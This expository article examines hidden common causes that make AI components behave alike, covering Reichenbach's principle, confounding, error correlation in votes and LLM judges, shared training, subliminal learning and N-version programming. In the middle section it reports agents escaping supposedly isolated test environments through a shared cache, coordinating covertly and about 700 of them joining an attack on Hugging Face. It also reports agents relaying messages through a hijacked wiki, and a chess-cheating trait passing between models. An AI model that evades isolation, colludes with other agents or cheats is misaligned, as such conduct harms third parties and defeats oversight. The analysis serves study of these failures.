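# Hidden common causes in AI systems with several components

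## Why several AI components can behave alike

A hidden common cause in an AI system with several parts is something that acts on two or more of the parts and makes them behave alike, even though none of them affects another. Many current systems could have one. For example, a company may run several agents (language models that work in a loop and use tools such as search), use another model as a judge to grade their output, and let all of them draw on one store of documents. If two of these parts fail on the same day or make the same odd choice, one may have influenced the other, or both may have learned from the same training data, received the same document or met the same hard question. These cases need different remedies, but telling them apart is harder than it looks, because a system's ordinary records can be the same whether or not its parts interact.

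### A small deployment

Suppose a retailer has two agents. Agent A replies to customers who want to return an order, and Agent B works in the accounts system and decides how much to refund. They have different instructions and run on separate servers, and nobody has built a way for them to exchange messages. Before answering, each agent queries the retailer's retrieval index, which searches the company's documents (the retrieval corpus) and adds the best-matching passages to the model's context. Both agents also run on the same base model, a general-purpose language model that an outside supplier trained.

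The single base model is realistic. The AI Agent Index, a 2025 survey of 30 agent products, found that almost all depended on a few foundation models, mostly from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families.

A *component* is a part of a deployed system whose behaviour an engineer can record separately. Here, each agent is a component, as is the index, and a judge would be one too if the retailer added it. A *common cause* affects two or more components and so makes their behaviour correlate without any of them affecting another. A *coupling* is a causal link from one component to another, so that changing the first changes the second. A *channel* is any path by which one component's output can reach another, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose.

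A causal graph shows these relations with a point for each thing that can vary and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. In the retailer's case, the points are the passage that the index returns, an error by A, and an error by B. If the passage alone links the agents, the graph is a fork, with arrows from the passage to A and B. If A influences B and the passage affects neither, the only arrow runs from A to B. If the passage affects both agents and A also influences B, the graph is a triangle. Each agent also has causes of its own, such as the randomness with which a language model picks its words. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) call these private causes in *Independent Opinions?*, a paper on when a group's opinions count as independent. Private causes produce no correlation as long as they are unrelated to one another.

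### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave a standard statement of the idea that a correlation calls for a causal explanation in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956, after his death. In his examples, people look for a blown fuse when both lamps in a room go out at once, and they suspect a shared meal when several actors fall ill. Hofer-Szabó quotes these examples in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, along with Reichenbach's summary: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause."

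If two events A and B happen together more often than their separate rates imply, then either A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out four conditions that C must meet in the last case. A and B must be independent of each other when C is present and also when C is absent, and C must make A more probable and B more probable. These conditions mathematically imply that A and B are correlated, which is why C counts as an explanation of the correlation.

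The two independence conditions matter most. Under them, the effects of a common cause are independent once the cause is held fixed. Reichenbach said that C *screens off* A from B, meaning that someone who already knows whether C occurred can't predict B any better by learning about A. An engineer who suspects the index can group the orders by the passage that the agents received and check whether the agents' errors are still correlated within each group.

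### The example in numbers

Suppose the index returns a misleading passage, such as an outdated returns policy, for 20% of orders. Each agent errs with probability 0.8 on those orders and 0.05 on the rest. Given the passage, the two agents err independently.

| | Share of orders | A errs | B errs | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Sound passage | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
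| All orders | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The bottom row is the average of the two rows above it, weighted by their shares. Each agent errs on 20% of orders (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05). Both err on 13% (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.0025), more than three times the 4% expected if agents with the same error rates erred independently.

*Error correlation* is the degree to which two components are wrong on the same items beyond what their separate error rates imply. Here the excess is 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09. Dividing it by the variance of a single agent's errors, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, gives a correlation of about 0.56. Hofer-Szabó derives the general formula for this excess as the product of the probability that the cause is present, the probability that it is absent, and the amounts by which it raises A's and B's chances of error. Here that product is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.09.

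If the misleading passage were present for *every* order, the product would be zero. Each agent would err 80% of the time, but their errors would be uncorrelated. A common cause produces a correlation in the recorded cases only if it varies across them, so this measure can't detect the worst kind of shared fault, one that is always present.

### Seeing an error and forcing one

Someone who sees A err on an order should expect B to err on it with probability 0.13 / 0.20 = 0.65, up from 0.20, even though nothing has passed from A to B. A's error is evidence about the index. It raises the probability of a misleading passage from 0.2 to 0.8, so B's expected error rate becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65.

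Suppose instead that an engineer overwrites A's reply with a wrong one on randomly chosen orders. This is an *intervention*, written do(A errs), because she sets the component's behaviour from outside instead of observing it. Her action cuts the arrow from the passage to A, so A's error is no longer evidence about the index, and B still errs 20% of the time. The 65% rate seen when A errs on its own therefore reflects how well A's errors predict B's, not any influence of A on B.

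An analyst with only the logs might estimate A's influence on B by comparing B's error rate after A's mistakes (65%) with its rate after A's correct replies (8.75%). The difference is about 56 percentage points, but the true effect is zero. This is called *confounding*, the distortion of an estimated causal effect by a common cause that the analysis leaves out.

More data of the same kind would not help. A second retailer could have a sound index but an agent B that reads A's reply before deciding on the refund. Suppose A errs on 20% of orders for reasons unrelated to the index, and B errs 65% of the time after a mistake by A and 8.75% of the time otherwise. At this firm too, each agent errs on 20% of orders and both err on 13%. The two firms' error logs would show the same proportions, however many orders they contain. Forcing A to err would distinguish the firms, because B's error rate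 would stay at 20% in the first and rise to 65% in the second.

More sophisticated statistics have the same problem. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it detects dependence of any shape, whereas a correlation coefficient detects only straight-line relations. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) uses mutual information to look for groups that form inside AI systems, and lists as a limitation that the measure cannot by itself distinguish direct interaction from common input. To tell them apart, an analyst needs either a record of the suspected common cause or an experiment. There are several ways to design an experiment on a live system, and some give stronger evidence than others.

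### How far the principle reaches

Reichenbach's principle concerns patterns over many cases and does not establish what happened in any one of them. If both of the retailer's agents err on a particular order, the probability that there was a misleading passage is about 98% (0.128 / 0.13). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theatre troupe in which tainted food is rarer and actors more often fall ill for other reasons. If both leads are sick on the same night, the probability that the food was tainted is only about 88%.

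Holding one common cause fixed also removes only the correlation due to that cause. Suppose the retailer's agents share an outdated passage and both struggle with orders that mix two currencies. Sorting by passage leaves the correlation due to the currencies, which an analyst may mistake for a coupling. A list of variables avoids this error if it is *causally sufficient*, meaning that it includes everything that directly causes two of its members. Under the *causal Markov condition*, the modern successor of Reichenbach's principle, once the direct causes of a variable in such a list are held fixed, nothing else in the list except the variable's own effects helps to predict it. Ordinary logs seldom come near causal sufficiency, because they record what each component produced but often omit which documents it received or what its model learned in training.

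Two quantities can correlate even if neither affects the other and they share no cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the example of sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain, which have both risen for centuries and so tend to be high in the same years. The error counts of two components will correlate in the same way if both creep upward over a year for unrelated reasons. One defence of the common cause principle is that such series are not repeated draws from a stable distribution, so the association in the sample is not evidence of the kind of correlation the principle covers. This defence is fair, but it makes the principle hard to apply to logs, since most logs are time series. A causal link can also exist without producing a correlation, for instance when two influences cancel out.

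### What correlation does to groups and votes

Companies often run several agents on one problem and average or count their answers, on the theory that individual mistakes cancel. How well this works depends on the correlation between them. Take $n$ components whose errors all have variance $s^2$, and let every pair have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\,r\bigr].$$

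The formula comes from adding up $n$ variances of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, then dividing by $n^2$. When $r = 0$, the variance of the average is $s^2/n$, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. When $r = 1$, it stays at $s^2$ however many agents there are, so averaging doesn't help. For values of $r$ in between, it never falls below $rs^2$. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) applies the formula to agents that share a base model, and splits each agent's error into a part common to all the agents and a part specific to that agent. Under this split, $r$ is the common part's share of the total variance, and averaging reduces only the rest.

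With the retailer's correlation of 0.56, ten agents provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more agents never raises that figure above 1.8. Small correlations also matter in large groups. At $r = 0.05$, a hundred agents provide about as much information as seventeen independent ones.

The same arithmetic applies to totals, and a large total can overload a system. Suppose that a hundred agents share a service and each calls it 20% of the time. If they decide independently, the service gets about 20 calls, give or take 4. If one shared signal drives them, as the passage drives the retailer's agents, the average is still 20, but the service now gets about 80 calls a fifth of the time and about 5 the rest of the time. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes this failure among agents that compete for a limited resource. They avoid overloading it when each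 randomises separately, but overload it when they apply similar reasoning to a shared history and so act together.

Political theorists have argued for two centuries about Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that if voters are each right more often than wrong, and independent given the truth, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) instead assumes that the truth affects jurors only through the evidence they share. Majority voting then corrects individual jurors' misreadings of the evidence but can't correct for misleading evidence, so as the jury grows, its reliability converges on the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

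The retailer's case fits this model exactly. When three copies of agent A vote on each order, the majority is wrong 18.5% of the time, compared with 10.4% if the copies erred independently. Five copies do slightly worse, at 18.9%, compared with 5.8% under independence. As more copies are added, the error rate rises towards 20%, which is both the error rate of a single agent and the share of orders with a misleading passage. With many copies, voting removes nearly all the private errors, but the majority almost always follows a misleading passage, whereas a single agent follows it 80% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as untenable the general hypothesis that huge voting bodies become infallible.

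The variance formula gives the same result whether $r$ comes from a shared document or from agents that copy each other, so it measures how much a group loses but doesn't identify the cause to fix.

### Two ways to be wrong

*Spurious coordination* is joint behaviour that looks like coupling but comes from a common cause. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) formed groups of four separate calls to one model and asked each call whether to take part in a group activity, with a target participation rate of one third. The calls could not communicate. When all four prompts contained the same random identifier, which had no bearing on the task, 91% of groups were unanimous with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 88% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Independent choices at the same participation rates would have made 19%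 and 22% of groups unanimous. An observer who saw only the choices would have good reason to suspect that the calls had coordinated with each other.

This mistake leads people to repair the wrong part of the system. If the retailer attributes its 13% joint failures to contagion and isolates A from B, the rate will stay at 13% and the outdated policy will still be in the index. People who suspect collusion will also investigate something that did not happen.

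*Hidden dependence* is the opposite mistake, in which a real coupling or shared dependency is missing from the available records. An engineer who counts the components as separate safeguards and multiplies the two error rates will plan for joint failure on 4% of orders and get 13%. The harm can be worse when the records omit a channel between components. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) recounts a July 2026 incident in which agents ran in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another but shared a cache of software packages. The agents noticed traces of each other in the cache and turned part of it into a message board. Outside investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board within a week, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that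 hosts AI models and datasets.

Analysing a single log can produce false evidence of coordination and also miss real communication. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed the edit history of a small German wiki that thousands of agents had taken over as a message board. His first test found highly significant coordination between agents (p ≈ 0.0005), but the result was invalid because he had kept only pairs of edits by different agents before testing whether different agents' edits clustered together. The false result came from this filter rather than a common cause, but it would have misled a reader in the same way. The corrected test instead suggested that single agents were editing in long sessions. Yet the agents were passing messages, and 31.6% of the revisions contained the vocabulary of relayed answers and status requests. Anyone who relied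 on the corrected test alone would have missed these messages.

### Four explanations of joint behaviour

The possible causes of similar behavior among components fall into four groups, the first of which is *training*. Models trained on similar data with similar methods develop similar blind spots, and models built on the same base model share nearly all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate.

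The *task* can also make components behave alike, even when the models have no common history. Some questions mislead almost everyone, and components that share nothing else will fail on those together. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat a problem's difficulty as a common cause. In their simplest model, every voter is more likely to be right than wrong on easy problems, and as likely to be wrong on hard problems as to be right on easy ones. As the number of voters grows, the accuracy of the majority vote converges on the share of problems that are easy.

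*Run-time inputs* are whatever the components receive while the system operates, such as retrieved passages, prompts, identifiers and the date. The retailer's outdated policy and the random identifier in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues are both examples. These inputs are usually the easiest of the three kinds of common cause to change, since an operator can replace a document in an afternoon but cannot retrain a supplier's model.

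The remaining possible explanation is *coupling*, in which one component's output reaches another through a designed or accidental channel and changes how the second component behaves. Of the four explanations, this is the only one in which forcing one component to err would change the other's behaviour.

Several of these explanations can apply at once, and in the retailer's deployment they would be hard to separate even in principle. The base model is the same for every order, so by itself it cannot make errors vary from one order to the next. It matters because it makes the same passages mislead both agents and the same questions difficult for both, so training acts here through the inputs and the task. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found signs of several causes at once when it compared which agents were right on the same questions. Agents on the same model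 family often succeeded and failed together. Correlations were often stronger when agents were arranged in a chain or a debate, where they saw each other's answers, than when they worked separately. The correlations were also much stronger on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, two sets of factual questions, than on three other benchmarks, including the arithmetic problems of GSM8K.

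## The first explanation: the models were trained alike

Training ends before a component handles its first order, so it can make two components behave alike even if they have no channel between them and share no documents. The retailer's agents are a simple example because they run on one base model. The stronger claim is that training also explains most of the similarity between rival companies' models.

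### How training histories overlap

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and rival companies take much of that text from the same public web. The penalty for each prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows the preceding text in the collection. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states as a theorem that models with different architectures approach the same next-word probabilities when they train on the same text, as far as their capacity and optimisation allow. If so, a misconception that is common on the web will become an error that the models share, whoever designed them.

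Two models may also be built on the same base model. A company can take a model that another company released, train it a little further (*fine-tuning*) and sell it under a new name. The new model keeps most of the original's knowledge and gaps.

One model may also learn from another's output, which costs less than paying people to write examples. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes models fine-tuned on text generated by Anthropic's Claude. A method for detecting what fine-tuning had added to these models repeatedly found a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in five unrelated subject areas. This was Claude's default name for a fictional expert, and the other models had learned it from Claude's text.

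After this, developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters or other models prefer. This *preference tuning* may be where models get their shared verbal habits. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with human writing and found that "flickered" was among the most overused words for 98.5% of them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research on the overuse of words such as "delve". That research found that neither architecture nor training data explained the overuse, but the pattern was consistent with it coming from preference tuning.

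### The same wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so agreement alone is weak evidence about their training. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg therefore took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Here Kim and colleagues measured the correlation between the models' departures from human ratings.

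Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would agree a third of the time if they picked at random. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the random rate is 13% and the average pair agreed 42% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than the random rate.

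Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to estimate how much each trait of a pair of models raises the pair's agreement when the other traits stay fixed. Adding up the coefficients gives the following rates of agreement on shared errors. "More accurate" means that both models are one standard deviation above the average accuracy.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among wrong options | 0.13 | 0.33 |
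| Average accuracy, different companies | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average accuracy, same company | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Average accuracy, same company and architecture | 0.54 | not recorded |
| More accurate, different companies | 0.45 | 0.74 |

On Hugging Face, sharing a company and architecture matters more than accuracy, while on HELM, accuracy matters far more than company. On the résumés, the effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from zero.

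The second row shows that most of the excess over chance is present even in pairs with no recorded kinship, which is hard to explain if shared training matters mainly through kinship between models. Shared training could still explain it, because every model on these leaderboards learned from the web. Since all the pairs have that history in common, the regression can't estimate its effect and leaves it in the baseline, much as the retailer's logs would show no correlation if the misleading passage were present on every order. But the baseline also includes the effect of anything else common to all the pairs, such as questions with one especially tempting wrong option, so it can't be attributed to training alone.

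One pair is much harder to explain without training. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed. Those were about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and the models' wrong answers differed on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relation between the two models. The difficulty of the questions can't explain the match, because other pairs faced the same questions and matched far less often. Most likely, the two models share most of their weights or one learned very closely from the other, though this is an inference from behaviour. For comparison, two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently a version of the other that also handles images, matched on 97% of their shared errors.

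### Judges and employers

Shared errors distort evaluation when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues tested this by using a judge model's own answers as the answer key. Relative to its true accuracy, a model then gains credit for each wrong answer it shares with the judge and loses credit for each question it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Judges inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They marked down stronger models, since a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it missed.

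Economists and computer scientists worry about the same effect in markets. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. Kim and colleagues summarise its theory as saying that monoculture can leave employers worse off. If every firm ranks applicants with the same algorithm, every firm overlooks the same good applicants.

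Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with their résumé ratings. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. With 20 different models, about 20% got none, which is closer to 0.3% than to 75% but still far more than independent choices would produce. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% isn't necessarily all error.

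In a second simulation, firms competed to hire one person each, and human ratings of the applicants were treated as correct. Firms did worst when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies because these models were more accurate, even though they were also more correlated than a random selection. An employer may therefore reasonably accept some correlation in exchange for accuracy.

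### Measuring likeness beyond chance

Measuring agreement on shared errors ignores how confident each model was, so it treats a model that barely prefers the wrong answer the same as one that is sure of it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that takes confidence into account, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement).

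They started from an older measure, *error consistency*, which counts the questions that two models both get right or both get wrong and compares that count with what independent models of the same accuracy would produce. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), so for them 82% counts as no similarity. But error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match. It also looks only at each model's top choice, so a model that gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49% appears to disagree completely with one that gives them 49% and 51%.

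CAPA fixes both problems by using the probabilities that the models give to the options. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that an answer drawn from one model would match an answer drawn from the other. Averaging over all the questions $D$ gives the observed agreement:

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

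Next comes the agreement to expect from independent models. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and suppose each question has $m$ options. Independent models would both choose the correct option with probability $a_1a_2$. If each spread its remaining probability evenly over the $m-1$ wrong options, the expected agreement would be

$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}.$$

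CAPA is the excess over this figure as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. The expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. A value of zero means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

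Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions, and multiple-choice versions of the same questions supplied each model's true accuracy. The judges' scores correlated with their similarity to the models they marked, at 0.84 on average. Part of this is because better models also tend to resemble a good judge, but after adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 marked the 7-billion-parameter version as 71% correct and Meta's larger Llama 3.1 as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

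They also found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two were less alike, and that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Kim and colleagues used a different measure and also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so this pattern probably isn't an artefact of either measure.

CAPA assumes that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A question with one tempting wrong option, or a wrong answer key, will therefore raise the score of models that have nothing in common. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that, for models that approve or reject items, the same CAPA score can correspond to very different correlations, depending on how often the models approve.

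### Results from 2026

Most of the models in these two studies are now old, but work from 2026 suggests that newer models have not drifted apart. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) tested models released after its main analysis was complete, and found that agreement between models from rival laboratories reached 75% of the level at which a model agrees with itself. It treats the apparent rise in agreement over generations as only suggestive, because newer models are also larger. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human figure is a necessary baseline, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared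 Error Across Models*, found an error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, so most of the correlation remains even between models from different families.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) is the most useful of these studies for the training explanation because it deals directly with tempting wrong answers. Tieman and Markou asked whether models that write alike also fail alike. They took models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two responses compressed together than separately, since text with shared patterns compresses better together. They then removed the part of this gain that remained when the characters in the responses were shuffled, which left similarity in how the text was ordered.

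The 38 models also answered questions from ten unrelated families of benchmarks. For each pair, Tieman and Markou estimated how often it would share a wrong answer by chance, using the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same questions. A wrong option that all the models tend to choose therefore raises both the expected and the observed rate. Pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten families, even after adjustments for capability and similarity of meaning. The correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers averaged −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12.

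This is good evidence that something the models carry from one task to another contributes to shared errors, though the correlation is modest. Training is the obvious source, but the measure would also pick up habits that come from each deployed model's prompts and sampling settings.

### Elias Thorne and the lighthouse

Early in 2026 a software engineer, Daniel May, noticed that chatbots kept telling stories about lighthouse keepers and clockmakers, often with a hero called Elias Thorne. Hardly anyone had searched for the name before late 2025. *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026) reported that books under that name had since appeared on Amazon, on subjects from cancer remedies to Greek mythology.

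The research behind Cole's story is *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* by Hamilton and Mimno (2026). They asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story, giving each model five short prompts a thousand times each. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the 20,000 stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

The Allen Institute publishes the training data of its model, OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 2.7 in a collection of contemporary novels and 4.0 in the fiction in OLMo 3's initial training data. Ordinary web text therefore can't account for the habit. The rate rose to 52.7 in the stories from the later stages of training. The share of stories containing any of the 11 words also rose with each of these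 stages, from 3.0% of those the model learned to imitate to 8.0% of those in its preference data and 10.9% of those in its reinforcement learning data. In total, 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in these later stages contained at least one of the words.

Hamilton told Cole how the same stories could have reached rival companies. An early ChatGPT model produced the replies in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, 166 of which contain the name "Elias". He said developers trained new models on WildChat and then used those models to generate more training data. This account combines learning from another model's output with preference tuning, and it fits the counts. But only OLMo 3's data is open to inspection, and Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain a model without the 3,053 stories to see whether the lighthouses would disappear. They also suggest that tuning favours these stories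 because the stories avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, but they call this speculation.

The habit extends beyond English. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found "Elias" among the most frequent invented names across 19 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Other names are specific to one developer. When Brzozowski and Chung asked three families of models for a fictional expert, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced "Aris Thorne" in 93% of its replies, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced "Elena Vasquez" in 66%. By Claude Sonnet 4.6, that figure had fallen to 6%. Every model received the same prompts, so neither the task nor the input can explain these differences, and the change between Claude versions suggests a cause in Anthropic's training.

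### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All the comparisons so far have used models as their developers happened to build them. Companies that share an architecture may also share data suppliers, release dates and methods, and a regression can adjust only for traits that someone recorded. Its coefficients can therefore be confounded in the same way as the retailer's estimate of A's influence on B. The solution in both cases is to intervene, which for training means building models that differ in one chosen respect.

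Research on *subliminal learning* comes closest to doing this. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the rest without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

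In the original work the trait passed between models with the same base but not between models with different ones, such as from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short argument for why a common starting point helps. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the shared base and $\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta$ those of the teacher, where $\Delta$ is the direction of its change and has length 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change. If training on the numbers moves the student by $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

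$$\|\delta\|^2-2\varepsilon\,\delta^{\top}\Delta.$$

For a small enough step, this is negative whenever $\delta$ points even partly in the direction $\Delta$. The student then moves closer to the teacher as a whole, including its preference for cats. The argument does not apply to two models that started from different parameters, because they have no common $\theta_0$.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer Qwen models with traits more serious than a preference for certain animals. They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student with the same base on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% in the best configuration. A student with a different base, Nvidia's Nemotron, stayed at about 9.5%, though it reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it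 on the task directly. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Students trained only on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the model's weights, but vanished when they trained all the weights. It also faded if the system prompt differed between training and testing. A few months later, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained all the weights of a much smaller model and did find the effect. So full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent the effect, but the effect may well be fragile in larger models.

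Tang and colleagues also tested the idea that a common base is necessary. They used families of small models that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. For each combination, they trained many students on a biased teacher's numbers and compared them with control students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
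|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was above chance in every row, so a common base is not necessary, contrary to what the first experiments suggested. A common base does make a large difference when students learn from number lists, but it gave no consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities. Developers often train small models on such probabilities, so traits may cross between model families more easily in practice than the number experiments imply. However, the traits here were mostly preferences for animals, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models (the family behind the first four rows) often came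 with some damage to the student's general language ability.

These experiments establish that training on another model's output can cause two models to behave alike, which leaderboard results can't show. They don't measure how much of the 60% agreement on Helm comes from training, because they track a planted preference and not mistakes on questions. To measure that, researchers could adapt the design by giving the same questions to models that differ only in starting weights, data order or text collection, and recording how far agreement on wrong answers falls with each change. The models Tang and colleagues used for most of their tests are probably too small for difficult exam questions, so the test would need easier questions or an expensive set of larger models. If agreement stayed high between models with no training text in common, the questions would account for much of the agreement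 now attributed to training.

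## The second explanation: the components face the same hard questions

Components with no shared history can still fail together because some parts of the work they both do are harder than others. If the retailer rebuilt agent B on a model trained on entirely different text, both agents might still make mistakes on orders that mix two currencies. The best evidence for this explanation predates language models and comes from programs that people wrote separately.

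### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from one specification, every program runs on each input, and a majority vote decides the output. Engineers hoped this would let them build very reliable systems from fairly reliable programs. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, they will both fail on one input in a million.

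Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they trusted.

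Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently, and on two inputs eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was stronger than that, with the count about 100 standard deviations above the expected value.

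Programs from different universities also failed together, including one Virginia program and one California program that did so 325 times. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

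But they also attributed these faults to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, and students at both universities may have learned those subjects in similar ways. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which addresses the same problem in AI-written programs, notes that programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. So even this experiment does not cleanly separate the effects of a hard task from those of a shared education.

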